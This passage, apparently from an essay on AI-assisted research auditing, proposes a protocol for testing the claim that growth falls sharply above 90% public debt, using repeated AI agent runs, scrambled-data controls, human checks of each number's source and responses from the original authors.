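The program certified less than a quarter of the numbers it examined, and people could trace most of the rest to the right source (57% in one sample and 72% in another). "Not certified" therefore means only that a person should check the number. A language model given the same evidence recognised more of the correct numbers than the program did, but it also accepted about three times as many misattributed ones.

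### A protocol for the claim about debt and growth

The claim that growth drops sharply once public debt exceeds 90% of GDP is a good test for these safeguards, because both sides' figures and arguments are on record. Suppose a finance ministry wants an audit of the claim before it sets a debt limit. The ministry pays for the audit, but an economist who defends the claim and one who disputes it write the agents' instructions together. A third person with no stake in the answer runs the agents and keeps the files.

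Before any analysis, that third person asks the original authors for their exact data, years and methods, which Herndon needed to explain the published figures. The authors also see a list of the choices the audit will vary, such as how to weight countries and which early postwar years to include. They can add to the list or object to it before anyone knows the results.

The two economists then fix the claim, the statistic and the decision rule. They might compare median growth in the 60–90% debt group with median growth above 90%, and agree how large a fall counts as "sharp". The published figures show how much hangs on this:

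| Smallest fall that counts as sharp | Reinhart and Rogoff's corrected figures (2.9% to 2.5%) | Herndon and colleagues' figures (2.9% to 2.3%) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 points | Sharp | Sharp |
| 0.5 points | Not sharp | Sharp |
| 1.0 point | Not sharp | Not sharp |

With a threshold of half a point, the critics' figures would support the claim and the original paper's figures wouldn't. Both economists already know these figures when they choose a threshold, but they can justify their choice by the decision at hand, for example as the smallest fall that would make the ministry change its debt limit. They can also publish the verdicts for neighbouring thresholds. They also set aside the years after 2009, which neither side used in 2013.

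The third person runs two models from different companies, each ten times under each of three instructions (neutral, hopeful and sceptical). That makes 60 runs, or about $100 at Miao and colleagues' price. Fixed code calculates the growth figures, so the agents can't mistype them, and the agents' folders don't contain the published results. The models will still have learned about the famous spreadsheet error in training, so an agent that reports it has to point to the faulty cells.

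Another 20 runs use scrambled data, in which each country's debt history is paired with another country's growth history, such as Belgium's debt with Canada's growth. Swapping whole histories preserves the resemblance between one year's growth and the next, which shuffling individual years would destroy. Patterns that all countries share in the same year would also survive, but an agent that regularly finds a sharp drop in growth at 90% in such data is finding it for the wrong reasons.

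Nobody can read 80 complete logs, and the searches for errors in them would produce many false alarms even from a checker with high recall. But a person has to read:

- **The list of countries and years behind each average.** A count of countries would have exposed Reinhart and Rogoff's spreadsheet error, and a count of years would have shown how much weight New Zealand's single year carried.
- **The code that builds this list**, before seeing what the agents found wrong with the paper.
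- **Every run whose verdict differs from the majority**, with its log, to find the choice that made the difference.
- **The source of each number in the final verdict.** If the verdict rests on five numbers and each has a 92% chance of being right, all five are right only 66% of the time (0.92⁵), so automatic certification isn't enough for these.

The person then applies the decision rule to the neutral runs and writes the verdict. After that, the third person opens the data for the years after 2009 and scores the claim on them once. The report includes this result whether or not it agrees with the verdict.

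The authors now get about four weeks to respond a second time, before publication. They receive the code, the estimates and the exact wording, but only those alleged errors that a person has confirmed. The auditors correct any mistake that the authors point out and rerun the affected calculations. An objection to a choice of method doesn't change the verdict, since the authors could have raised it at the start, but the auditors print it next to the result it concerns.

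A reply can also contain new information, such as the fuller New Zealand data in Reinhart and Rogoff's corrected figures. If the result then depends on which of two historical series the auditors use, they run the fixed calculation with both and report both results, noting that they added them after everyone had seen the verdict.
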